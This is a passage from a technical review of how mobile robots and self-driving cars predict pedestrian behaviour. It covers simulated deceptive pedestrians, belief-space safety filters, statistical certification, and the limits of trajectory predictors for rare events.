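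The planner was also more permissive than the 2018 one. It penalised positions with a collision probability of 10% or more instead of forbidding them. If it could not find a clear path within a tenth of a second, the robot kept following its previous one. Liu and colleagues' robot also fell back on its last approved manoeuvre, but that manoeuvre always ended in a stop.

Lu and colleagues report near misses between the robot and people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour. Faster computing lets the robot detect these differences sooner but does not correct the model. The researchers also saw people change course because of the robot, which their model leaves out.

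A lower average prediction error does not necessarily make a robot better. In the block-building experiment that Stratton and colleagues ran, the robot used a different method to predict people's movements in each of four trials and ignored people in the fifth. The four methods' predictions over the next 4.8 seconds were wrong by 0.9 to 1.5 m on average, in a space only 3.5 m wide. Assuming that people would keep their current velocity gave the lowest error at both sites.

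Lower prediction error was associated with slightly lower combined productivity for the robot and the people, and made no clear difference to how uncomfortable people felt. One reason is that predictions with the same average error can be wrong in different ways. If the robot underestimates someone's speed, it may try to pass in front of them and end up blocking their path. The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest, but participants found it less comfortable than the one with a learned predictor. Ignoring people had few consequences at a top speed of 0.3 m/s, so we can infer little about faster robots from this result.

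### Has the person noticed the robot?

Someone who has seen the robot will often avoid it, and someone who hasn't will not. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, reduce this difference to one hidden number, a, which they call the danger awareness coefficient. They assume that a person chooses the action with the lowest cost:

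cost = distance to the goal + effort + a × penalty for being near the robot

The value of a is 1 for a "concerned" person and 0 for an "unconcerned" person, who has not seen the robot or leaves safety to it. The robot predicts what each kind of person would do and updates its belief about a from what it sees.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* applies the idea to a real robot, with settings that make the robot's belief about whether a person is concerned change very quickly. The model gives the person 25 possible velocities. It assigns half of the probability to the best one and spreads the other half evenly over all 25, so the best has a probability of 0.52 and each of the others 0.02. If a person takes the step that is best for someone concerned but not for someone unconcerned, the likelihood ratio is 26, and a belief of 0.50 that they are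 concerned rises to 0.96. The belief would rise just as much if the person happened to swerve the same way to greet a friend. If the best step is the same for both kinds of person, the belief does not change, which is likely while the person and the robot are still far apart.

In the trial, a person and the robot moved towards each other while a laser scanner tracked the person's legs. The robot distinguished the two kinds of behaviour and, by the paper's measure, deviated 62% more from its path for the unconcerned person. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s in each direction. The paper does not report the number of participants.

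Hosseinzadeh and colleagues also let the robot warn people. They simulated a self-driving car meeting 1,000 pedestrians, of whom half were concerned, a quarter were unconcerned, and a quarter were unaware of the car until it warned them. With warnings, the car slowed down about 90% less often and made about 70% fewer full stops. The new planner slowed the car about half as often as the 2018 planner of Fisac and colleagues and made about 70% fewer full stops. But the simulated pedestrians followed the same kind of cost function that the new planner assumed, while the older planner assumes that people never react. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of having the right model of pedestrians more than that of using this particular model.

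The new planner, like many earlier ones, limits the risk at each step separately. With a 10% limit at each of five steps, the total risk of a plan could in principle approach 50%. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues describe their calculation as possibly conservative, which is true of the risk calculated for each step but not of the plan as a whole.

A warning also has to get people's attention. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study in which most passers-by did not notice a robot in a public place. Adding an animated flag pole made no significant difference, but a sound made more people glance at the robot, including some who had been looking at their phones.

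Posture can show a robot that a person is distracted earlier than avoidance does, because someone looking down at a phone holds their arms and head differently. Tadano, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning*, trained a classifier to recognise this posture from camera images. It correctly classified 58 of 61 test images. In one or two of its three errors, it made the dangerous mistake of classing a distracted person as attentive; the paper's text and results table give different counts.

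In 252 trials, twelve graduate students walked towards a robotic wheelchair in a corridor 3 m wide. They walked normally, texted, or switched between the two on the way. The robot added a margin of 0.3 m around the predicted path of an attentive person and 0.5 m around that of a distracted one. Participants rated its movement 4.89 out of 7 for smoothness, compared with 4.14 when it used 0.5 m for everyone, and the journeys took equally long either way.

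Tadano and colleagues attribute the better ratings to avoidance that was easier for people to understand. The robot swerved further with the adaptive margin in 10 of the 12 participants' trials, which they explain by the margin's wider safety region. That can't be the full explanation, because the adaptive margin was never wider than the fixed one. When people started texting halfway, some found the robot's avoidance unsteady or unclear. The robot also planned around only the most probable of six predicted paths, so it was not prepared for a sudden turn even when it correctly judged that someone was distracted.

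Clear robot movement may help even people who are not paying full attention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, 2026) describes a hallway experiment with 45 participants. People walked smoothly around a robot whose intentions were easy to read, even when they were distracted, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

### What small trials can show about rare behaviour

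The chance that a robot hits someone depends on how often people do each thing and on how the robot copes when they do:

P(collision) = Σ P(behaviour) × P(collision | behaviour), summed over the behaviours

Trials like these measure the second factor well. Experimenters can put a spill on the floor or ask people to text, then see how a robot copes with behaviour they might otherwise wait weeks to observe. But because they arranged the behaviour, they can't use the trial to estimate how common it is.

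Even the overall collision rate is hard to judge from a small number of encounters. If n independent encounters pass without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 48 encounters, that is about 6%. A robot that hit someone in 3% of encounters would get through 48 without a collision nearly a quarter of the time. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, experimenters would need about 3,000 encounters without a collision.

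Repeated trials with the same people provide less evidence about how people behave than the same number of trials with different people. If one person in ten has a certain habit, there is a 28% chance that none of 12 students has it, and it would then be missing from all 252 encounters with them.

Instructions and recruitment remove more of the unusual behaviour, such as a child chasing a ball. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), ten men with an average age of 23 walked towards a robot after being told to react to it as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. People following that instruction have seen the robot and intend to avoid it. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 20 of the 32 volunteers were already familiar with mobile robots, which the paper describes as likely to bias them in the robots' favour. Stratton and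 colleagues told their participants, who were all under 40, to walk at a natural pace and not to talk.

Motion capture also hides failures caused by late or missed detection, because it continuously gives the robot everyone's position. In the corridor trial by Tadano and colleagues, a basic version of the robot that relied on laser scanners detected the pedestrian only 39% of the time. Because it often failed to swerve, its average closest distance was 1.74 m, compared with about 1 m for the versions that used a camera. Tadano and colleagues warn that this figure is an artefact, but a reader who saw only the distances might conclude that the laser version was the safest.

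## Simulations in which the person's behaviour misleads the robot

Researchers can simulate thousands of encounters, including some in which the person is trying to make the robot fail. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against a self-driving car. The car narrowed its allowed action set as it inferred what sort of person was crossing the road, and the opponent learned to move in ways that made this hard to infer. Hu later ran 20,000 encounters in the same simulation and recorded how often the car's inference failed and what happened when it did.

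### Dropping hypotheses instead of actions

The δ-likely actions exclude any single action that is too improbable once the robot has averaged over the possible intents. The belief-space safety filter applies its threshold to the intents themselves, or more generally to hypotheses about the person. For each hypothesis θ, the designer specifies a set A_θ(x) of actions that such a person might take in state x. The allowed action set combines the sets for every hypothesis that is still probable enough:

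U_H(x, b) = all actions in A_θ(x), for every θ with b(θ) ≥ ε_θ

In the simulation, the person is either on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can cross the road in either direction at up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can cross in only one direction, at up to 8 m/s. The car keeps each hypothesis while its belief in it is at least 0.2. If its belief in the Segway falls below 0.2, the car guards only against speeds of up to 2 m/s, so the distance it allows for the person to cover in the next second drops from 8 m to 2 m.

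A threshold that suits two hypotheses may not suit nine. With a threshold of 0.2, the car can never drop both the pedestrian and the Segway, because their probabilities add up to 1. But the car also considers nine possible destinations, and if these start out equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.11. The same threshold would drop all of them before the person moved. Hu and colleagues use 0.05 for destinations in one of their examples. They suggest choosing the threshold by testing the robot's inference on a large dataset, and they list the need to choose it carefully as one of the method's limitations. With a threshold of zero, the robot guards against every hypothesis all the time.

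A dropped hypothesis comes back as soon as its probability rises above the threshold again. The safety analysis allows for this by playing the usual game between robot and person over the joint state of positions and belief:

V(x, b) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H in U_H(x, b) of V(x⁺, b⁺) }

The symbols are the same as in the earlier safety game, but each action now changes the robot's future beliefs as well as everyone's positions. The imagined person can gain by keeping their type ambiguous now and exploiting the robot's uncertainty later, and the robot can gain by making that type clearer.

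In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements as the car approached. The car then turned left, and the person responded by moving in a direction only a pedestrian can go. The car no longer had to allow for a Segway's speed of 8 m/s, so it turned right and passed in front of the person.

### The inference condition

The guarantee holds only if the person's action at every step belongs to A_θ(x) for at least one hypothesis that is still above its threshold, even if that hypothesis is not the true one. For example, a Segway rider crossing at 1 m/s is within the limits assumed for a pedestrian, so the car still accounts for the rider's motion even if it has wrongly dropped the Segway hypothesis.

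A person can still physically take an action that the robot has stopped considering. The designer assumes that the person's earlier movements will give enough warning, but that assumption can fail even when the person isn't trying to deceive the robot.

Suppose a Segway rider is waiting at the kerb. The car models each type's crossing speed as a Gaussian centred on the middle of its range, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a rider. If both have a standard deviation of 2 m/s, standing still is 7.4 times as likely for a pedestrian as for a rider. Observing this once lowers the car's belief that the person is on a Segway from 0.50 to 0.12, and the car stops considering that possibility. If the rider then sets off at 4 m/s, the car is unprepared for that step, although observing the movement restores the belief to 0.50. If the car had observed the rider standing still twice, it would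 be unprepared for two steps.

By contrast, someone who crosses at 2 m/s in the rider's direction is equally far from both averages, so the car's belief stays at 0.50 however long it observes them, and it remains prepared for both types.

To test the guarantee itself, Hu and colleagues simplified the simulation to five dimensions, few enough to solve the equation accurately on a grid. The car never failed in 1,000 encounters with an opponent who always met the condition. When they let the opponent also take actions from hypotheses with a belief as low as 0.05, while the car still used a threshold of 0.2, the car failed in 3.3% of encounters. A car that guarded against both types throughout never failed in either test, but it took about 6.3 seconds on average to get past, compared with 4.7 to 4.8 seconds for the car that used the threshold.

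### Eighteen dimensions and a trained opponent

The full simulation needs 18 numbers to describe a situation: five for the car, two for the person's position, two for the beliefs about the person's type and nine for the beliefs about their destination. Grid methods become impractical beyond about seven, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks for the car and its opponent by having them play against each other. During training, the simulator replaced any opponent action outside the allowed set with one inside it, so the car never practised against anyone who broke the inference condition.

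The completion rates given earlier for Hu's simulation come from 1,000 trials against a trained opponent. They were 99.8% with the belief-space filter and 37.6% with a filter that ignores belief and guards against every hypothesis. The car stayed safe, neither hitting the person nor leaving the road, in 94.3% of trials with the belief-space filter and 77.7% with the other.

Hu's completion rates appear to include every run that ended before the ten-second time limit, even if the car crashed. The 99.8% rate cannot refer only to safe completions, because only 94.3% of that car's runs were safe. *Deception Game* reports the same two failure rates, 5.7% and 22.3%, but counts a crash as an incomplete task. By that measure, the belief-space method finished safely in 94.1% of trials and the other method in 15.4%.

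The 94.3% appears to refer to an opponent whom the simulator kept within the allowed action set, since *Deception Game* reports the matching failure rates for that opponent. The 2023 trials also included three other opponents and two other planners for the car, one that permanently dropped unlikely hypotheses and one that trusted whichever hypothesis was most likely. The table gives the share of unsafe runs in each case.

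| Opponent | Belief-space method | Guards against every hypothesis | Drops hypotheses for good | Trusts the likeliest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, kept within the allowed set | 5.7% | 22.3% | 31.2% | 40.7% |
| Deceptive, free to leave the allowed set | 36.4% | 8.1% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| Hostile, trained without the car's belief | 1% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Noisily rational walker | 0.5% | 5.2% | 6% | 10.3% |

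When the opponent could break the inference condition, the belief-space method failed more than four times as often as the method that ignores belief. Its safety advantage therefore depends on that condition holding, though it was still much better at getting past the person before time ran out. The belief-space method did best on both safety and getting past in time with the noisily rational walker, which is probably the closest of the four to an ordinary pedestrian.

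In theory, guarding against more actions should not make a car crash more often from a state it can keep safe, and in the five-dimensional version the more cautious car never crashed. The 22.3% probably reflects errors in the trained networks and starting positions from which this car could not guarantee safety. Unexpectedly, the same car did better when its opponent had more freedom, which also suggests that the networks do not closely approximate the exact solution.

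Breaking the condition does not always cause a crash. In one run, the car started with a belief of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each of the eight other destinations, which put those eight below the threshold of 0.05. As the person moved, a destination across the road rose above the threshold and the car began to guard against it. The person later turned abruptly towards destinations that the car had dropped, but the car restored those hypotheses in time and passed safely. From the same start, the planner that permanently dropped hypotheses hit the person, as did the one that relied on the most likely hypothesis. The planner that guarded against every hypothesis stopped the car and ran out of time.

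Hu and colleagues also tried the method without a hand-written list of hypotheses. They used the Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts 64 possible paths for another vehicle, and treated each path as a hypothesis. The car allowed for deviations from the predicted values of up to 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering angle, and ignored paths with a probability below 0.05. The simulated driver learned to steer in ways that shifted the network's predictions, and small deviations could change them dramatically. The car coped with this in the examples they show, but they tested only one junction.

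### What happened when inference failed

For the larger test, Hu started all 20,000 encounters in states where the trained network put V at 0.1 or more, so the car should have been able to stay safe. It failed in 438. The inference condition broke at some point in 475 encounters, and 338 of those were unsafe. Separating the two groups gives very different failure rates:

| Inference condition | Encounters | Unsafe | Failure rate |
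|---|---|---|---|
| Held throughout | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |
| Broke at some point | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| All encounters | 20,000 | 438 | 2.2% |

About 2.4% of the encounters account for 77% of the failures. The failure rate was 71% in these encounters and 0.5% in the rest, a difference so large that wrong inference is very likely the main cause. Some of these encounters might have ended badly anyway, since a sudden movement at close range is hard to predict and avoid. The 100 other failures must have a different cause, because an exact solution would have prevented all of them. They give a rough measure of the error in the neural networks.

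Hu used conformal prediction to turn the total into a certificate, which here means working out how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If it were 2.66%, the chance of seeing 438 or fewer failures in 20,000 encounters would be about one in 100,000, so Hu certifies that at least 97.34% of encounters like these are safe.

One way to raise that figure is to require a larger safety margin everywhere. When Hu required V to be at least 0.7 at the start, the certified rate rose to 98.7%. However, the filter then rejects many starting states in which the car's inference would have worked.

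### Certifying only where inference should work

Hu's alternative is to exclude from the certificate the starting states in which inference is likely to fail. The remaining states form the trusted inference region. A state belongs to this region if V is high enough and a separate classifier predicts that the inference condition will hold for the whole encounter.

To train the classifier, Hu simulated encounters from a million random starting states and labelled each by whether the condition held throughout. The classifier rejected 4.67% of 200,000 further states and misclassified 0.92% of them. Hu then ran 20,000 new encounters from inside the trusted region, again with V at 0.1 or more. Unsafe encounters fell from 438 to 107, and the certified safety rate rose to 99.21%.

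Inference had failed in 101 of those 107 encounters, so the classifier still missed some dangerous cases. Failures with correct inference also fell, from 100 to six. This suggests that the classifier also removed starting states that were difficult for other reasons, and that better inference explains only part of the improvement.

At the start of an encounter, the car checks once whether it is in the trusted region. If it is, it uses the belief-space filter. If not, it can hand control back to the human driver, if there is one. Otherwise, it can switch to a more cautious filter, if one is available and has its own certificate for that state.

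That second requirement is hard to meet. The obvious backup is a filter that guards against every hypothesis, but the trained version was unsafe in 22.3% of the trials in this simulation. A delivery robot with no driver and no certified backup would have no safe option within Hu's scheme for roughly one start in 21. It might stop, but stopping in the road brings risks the simulation doesn't measure.

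Encounters can also last longer than the ten seconds the certificate covers. Hu suggests repeating the check during the encounter. The car could then leave the trusted region halfway across a junction, where handing over control is harder than at the start.

### One opponent's way of misleading the car

The certificate applies to encounters with one simulated opponent. The classifier also depends on that opponent, since it learned from simulated encounters which states lead to bad inference. Both the failure rate and the boundary of the trusted region could be wrong for someone who moves differently.

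Hu acknowledges that this is not a worst-case guarantee, but argues that testing against a highly exploitative opponent is still useful. A less aggressive person would typically create situations no more dangerous than those in the test, so the failure rate should be no higher. This argument is plausible for people who behave like a milder version of the opponent, but less convincing for those who mislead the car in a different way.

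The trained opponent tends to keep the car's belief close to evenly split between the two hypotheses. Similarly, when Bajcsy and colleagues calculated how a walker could delay a robot's inference for as long as possible, the resulting path was a zigzag. An uncertain robot drives cautiously and keeps both hypotheses above the threshold, so it stays prepared for either. The inference condition is at greater risk when the robot is confident and wrong.

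People who set out to deceive seem to favour moving towards a wrong goal first. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, asked six novices and a professional animator to design movements that would hide which of several goals a simple on-screen robot was heading for. In 67% of cases, the novices exaggerated the movement towards a wrong goal before going to the real one. They switched back and forth between goals in 14% of cases and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5%. Most thought the robot should move quickly at the end, to reach the real goal before an observer could work out where it was going.

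In the room with two doors, someone could use this trick by walking 3 m straight towards the left-hand door. By the earlier calculation, the robot's belief that the person is heading for the right-hand door would fall from 0.50 to about 0.10. A robot with a belief threshold of 0.2 would stop considering that door and be unprepared for a sharp turn towards it. Someone who had really been heading left and then changed their mind would make the same movement.

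The opponent in *Deception Game* had no reason to learn this trick. During training, it could make the car drop a hypothesis, but the simulator then prevented it from taking the actions that the car had stopped guarding against. Training therefore rewarded the opponent more for confusing the car than for using decoys. Dragan and colleagues studied seven people designing movements on a screen, so their percentages may not carry over to pedestrians, but their results are still a reason to test the filter against an opponent trained without that restriction.

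### Do people try to mislead robots?

Some people do interfere with driverless cars on purpose. In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) disguised drivers as car seats so that the cars appeared to drive themselves. Over four years and five studies in three countries, they observed ten cases of people deliberately antagonising the cars, in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive. The count is little guide to how often this happens, and people can antagonise a car without misleading its predictions.

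Carscoops (2026) reported a stunt that comes closer to deception. A man hid behind a pole and jumped out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi, apparently to see whether it would stop in time, and it did. He didn't have to disguise his movements, because a car can observe almost nothing of someone behind a pole. The car then has to rely on its starting belief and on how cautiously it passes places where someone could be hiding. The simulated car always had information about the person's movements, so its certificate does not cover this situation.

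A robot might also notice that it is being misled without working out how. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues add an anomaly detector to an agent that reasons about its opponents. If an opponent's behaviour doesn't fit the agent's beliefs, the agent stops relying on those beliefs and switches to a separate policy that deters the opponent with a credible threat. Although a car can't reasonably threaten a pedestrian, it could use the same kind of detector to decide when to start guarding against every hypothesis. Like the confidence-aware planners, it could do this only after the suspicious behaviour had begun.

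### More realistic simulated pedestrians

A simulated person who behaves unrealistically can also make a robot too cautious. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the distance at which a simulated car starts an emergency stop, using three different sets of encounters with pedestrians. The first set used a rule-based jaywalker who might dash out, freeze in the road or retreat. The other two used pedestrians whose perception, decisions and movement followed a model of human behaviour, with one set made up of the riskiest encounters and the other of randomly chosen ones.

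Wang and colleagues tested all three versions, and the original car, in 100 encounters with human-like pedestrians. The smallest gap is the shortest time between the car and the pedestrian passing the point where their paths cross, and they treated any gap below 1.5 seconds as unsafe.

| How they adjusted the car | Smallest gap | Encounters with sharp braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
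| No adjustment | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Against the jaywalker | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |
| Against risky human-like pedestrians | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Against random human-like pedestrians | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |

Preparing for the jaywalker kept the car safe but made it brake too early, while preparing for random encounters left some gaps too short. The comparison is biased towards the human-like versions because the test used the same pedestrian model that had shaped them. It also covers only one car and one pedestrian at a zebra crossing. Even so, it supports choosing difficult cases from realistic behaviour instead of inventing the most hostile behaviour possible.

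Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) simulate a pedestrian on busier roads in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*. The simulated pedestrian sees only some of the nearby vehicles, misjudges distances, reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds and takes about 0.35 seconds on average to start a new movement. They trained it to balance safety against waiting time and effort. It reproduces ten kinds of behaviour documented in real pedestrians, including accepting smaller gaps in traffic after a long wait, and running or stepping back when a car gets too close.

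One of the ten behaviours is starting to cross and then retreating to the kerb. After the retreat, a car might discard the hypothesis that the pedestrian means to cross, just before they try again. Hu's verification could use this pedestrian instead of the trained deceiver to measure how often ordinary hesitation violates the inference condition.

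## What recordings of human movement show about rare actions

Recordings of people in everyday life can show how often they do unusual things, which simulations and staged trials cannot. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, used recordings of motorway traffic to test whether models of human behaviour give the right probabilities for rare actions. They concluded that the models fail at the level of safety that road traffic needs, and that collecting more data will not fix this in the near future.

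### How rare is rare enough

If a robot's guarantee fails with probability δ in each 10-second planning horizon, the average time between failures is 10/δ seconds. Cheng and colleagues looked for the lowest δ that researchers had used with each kind of model.

| δ per 10 seconds | Average time between failures | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 minutes | Lowest found for quantile regression |
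| 0.01 | 17 minutes | Lowest found for noisily rational models |
| 0.001 | 2.8 hours | Lowest found for Gaussian models |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 years | Upper estimate for human drivers, from US crash data |
| 10⁻⁸ | 32 years | What Cheng and colleagues say road use needs |

In this argument, every departure from the predicted region counts as a safety failure, although many would be harmless. If only one departure in 1,000 led to a collision, a δ of 10⁻⁵ would meet the same target. The designer would then have to establish the one-in-1,000 figure, which depends on how close the robot drives to the edge of the region. The target also reflects the harm a car can do, so a higher rate of contact could be acceptable for a robot limited to 0.3 m/s.

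### Testing the models on motorway traffic

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of recordings of 110,000 vehicles, filmed by a drone hovering beside motorways at six sites near Cologne. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so they probably drove as usual. But it flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., so the recordings show no driving on ice, in fog or in the dark.

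Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into 10-second pieces. Each model received the first two seconds, along with the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and had to predict the other eight seconds. They made the task easier than it would be on a real road. The models trained on situations that closely matched the test cases, with the car's path over the first two seconds differing by less than 2 feet (0.6 m). The models also received each driver's target lane, which a real car would have to infer. Because robots replan often, the researchers counted a departure only if it happened within a two-second replanning horizon.

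Even so, the Gaussian model was roughly right only for δ of 0.01 or more. At lower thresholds, cars left the predicted region more often than the model predicted, with the gap growing to several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians were no more accurate in the tail. A mixture helps when drivers choose between a few manoeuvres, but these models were already given the target lane, and the errors came from variation in how drivers reached it.

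The noisily rational model had the same problem. In this test, a path's value falls in proportion to its squared distance from the best path, so the formula exp(βQ) gives a Gaussian.

Quantile regression assumes no particular shape. It finds the smallest convex tube that contains a share 1 − δ of the recorded paths, much like the areas that Driggs-Campbell and colleagues used. Quantile regression was much more accurate than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1 but quickly got worse below that, because few or no recorded paths lie outside a tube meant for very rare events. Scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all the sampled paths, got δ down to only about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 similar trajectories.

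The measured errors at the lowest thresholds depend on very few vehicles. With δ at 10⁻⁸, a model predicts about 0.001 departures in 110,000 ten-second pieces, so a single swerving car would make the observed count about 900 times the prediction. But the errors begin at higher thresholds, where departures are much more common, which makes them harder to attribute to a few vehicles.

Models that infer a person's goal have the same difficulty. Suppose the directions to the two doors were always 90° apart and each one-metre step were independent evidence. A person walking straight towards the left-hand door would need to take ten steps before the odds against the right-hand door reached 100 million to one, but if they started 4 m up the room, they would be through the door in about four steps.

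### Why better average predictions do not fix the tail

Suppose cars drift sideways from their predicted paths with a standard deviation of 20 cm, except for one in 10,000, which swerves 3.5 m into the next lane. The average error is about 16 cm. Halving the error from ordinary drift would lower this average by 8 cm, while predicting every swerve correctly would lower it by about a third of a millimetre. Developers who compete on average error therefore have almost no reason to work on swerves.

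Improving the average can even make the tail worse. The Gaussian that best fits these cars has a standard deviation of 20.3 cm. A swerve is then 17 standard deviations out, with a modelled probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, while its true probability is 10⁻⁴. Halving the ordinary drift reduces the best-fit standard deviation to 10.6 cm and puts the swerve 33 standard deviations out, so the model gives it an even lower probability although drivers swerve as often as before.

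The designer could widen the region until it covers the swerve, but because the model cannot predict which car will swerve, the region would have to extend 3.5 m to both sides of every car all the time. In Cheng and colleagues' data, a tube five standard deviations wide, which they equate with a δ of about 10⁻⁷, spread into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive alongside.

### Ninety-five years of observation

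By the 3/n rule used earlier for trials, observers who want 95% confidence that a rate is below 10⁻⁸ need about 3 × 10⁸ independent windows with no departures. At 10 seconds each, that is 3 × 10⁹ seconds, or 95 years of watching one driver continuously. If one departure occurred, they would need about 150 years.

The median vehicle in the highD recordings is in view for 13.6 seconds, enough for roughly one window. Even if none of the 110,000 vehicles had left its predicted region, the true rate could be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 3,000 times the target. *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025) reports that Argoverse 2, a dataset widely used to train predictors, holds 763 hours of driving. That is about a month if only the recording car is counted.

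*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) reports that the highD drone had more than 20 vehicles in view on average, so one drone could in principle collect the windows in under five years instead of 95. The vehicles would cover about 120 million km in that time.

Cheng and colleagues' estimate is far larger, at trillions of kilometres. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion km in 2018. The smaller figure is the data needed to check one fixed region, with all situations pooled together, while Cheng and colleagues estimate how much data a model needs to learn an accurate region that depends on the situation. They found that the lowest δ at which quantile regression was still accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so events ten times rarer needed ten times as many recordings. They extrapolated this trend to δ = 10⁻⁸, far beyond their data,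 so the exact distance is uncertain.

A theoretical lower bound supports the trend. To keep the error below δ, the number of examples N must grow at least as fast as:

(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + VC/δ

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the model's regions are. A model that adapts to more situations has a higher VC and needs more data. Because the bound applies to any method that learns such regions, Cheng and colleagues do not expect a better one to avoid it.

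Another shortcut, called extreme value analysis, is to fit a curve to near misses and extend it to collisions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that the resulting collision estimates depend heavily on how the analyst measures a near miss.

Cheng and colleagues argue that combining predictors of human behaviour does not achieve the very low failure rates that engineers often reach by combining independent components. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 100 million. But two predictors tracking the same driver will probably both fail to predict the same swerve, so using both may be little safer than using one.

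### Have predictors improved since 2021?

Gaussian mixtures remain a de facto standard for predicting road users' movements, according to *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026). *AeroCast* (2026) notes that most evaluations of models that predict several possible futures test the probabilities only indirectly, for example by measuring the error of the best of K guesses. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) points out that this error can fall without the probabilities becoming more accurate.

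In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how often extreme prediction errors occur, using highD and other driving recordings. Their neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead, along with a standard deviation. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution, about one in 1.7 million would exceed five standard deviations. On highD, errors that large were about 54,000 times as common for sideways acceleration and 44,000 times as common for forward acceleration, making up between 1% and 3% of all errors.

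The Gaussian shape is only part of the problem. At one of the six sites, more than 5% of the sideways errors exceeded five predicted standard deviations. No distribution of any shape can have more than 4% of its values over five standard deviations from its mean, so the network must also have predicted too small a spread.

Chen and colleagues propose a curve that falls more slowly. The probability of an error larger than s standard deviations is:

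δ(s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), with a positive and k negative

The curve's parameters, a and k, were fitted to each set of recordings. On highD, errors beyond five standard deviations were 0.67 times as common as the curve predicted for sideways acceleration and 0.85 times as common for forward acceleration. These predictions were much more accurate than the Gaussian's.

They also used both models to simulate traffic. The Gaussian version produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where real drivers would have had about 70. The new curve gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for real drivers. The test statistic they report implies that the 3.1 figure is based on only four or five simulated crashes, so it is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

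The new curve does not solve the problem at δ = 10⁻⁸. For forward acceleration at the first highD site, a region with that δ would extend to 132 standard deviations, compared with 5.7 for a Gaussian. At the sixth site it would extend to about 20,000 standard deviations, an acceleration no car could produce. The real tail must therefore fall faster than the curve somewhere beyond the recorded events, but the recordings cannot show where.

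Models that predict pedestrian movement have trouble with much more common events. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested four networks on recordings from four public places. Each network predicted a Gaussian for a person's position at every step over the next 4.8 seconds. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, the share of positions more than d standard deviations from the centre is exp(−d²/2), so about 99% of positions should fall within three standard deviations.

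The usual training method can reward a network for predicting too small a spread. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues retrained the networks so that their errors, measured in predicted standard deviations, would follow the distribution a Gaussian implies.

| Network | Average error, usual training | Positions inside the 99% region | Average error, retrained | Positions inside the 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
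| Plain LSTM | 1.06 m | 89% | 0.78 m | 93% |
| Social-LSTM | 0.95 m | 89% | 0.77 m | 94% |
| Social-STGCNN | 1.48 m | 88% | 1.05 m | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 0.56 m | 77% | 1.11 m | 96% |

With the usual training, the network with the lowest average error had by far the worst 99% region. People left the region about 23 times as often as a 99% region allows. Retraining reduced this to about four times. It also doubled the network's average error, but nearly all of the increase came from one small dataset. On the rest of the data, the error rose by only 3 or 4 cm.

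Predicted coverage was less accurate in new places, even with the new method. When Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained DSTIGCN on three places and tested it on a fourth, the average gap between predicted and actual coverage, across 100 confidence levels, was 15 percentage points with the new method and 20 with the old. When they trained and tested it on the same place, the gaps were 6 and 11 points. This fits the assessment in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) that current systems often underestimate uncertainty in new or complex situations.

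Some developers train predictors specifically on rare cases. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) generated extra examples of movements that a predictor had got wrong, and halved its rate of extreme errors. *SAIL* (2026) found that the models it was compared with tended to predict smooth braking, so they overestimated how far a car braking hard would travel before stopping. Better predictions of such events make a robot safer, but they do not give the probability of the events that the predictor still misses.

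These results confirm the 2021 finding about Gaussian models and show that better training or a different curve can correct much of the error for events as common as one in 100. None of them covers a probability near 10⁻⁸, and the data requirement has not changed.

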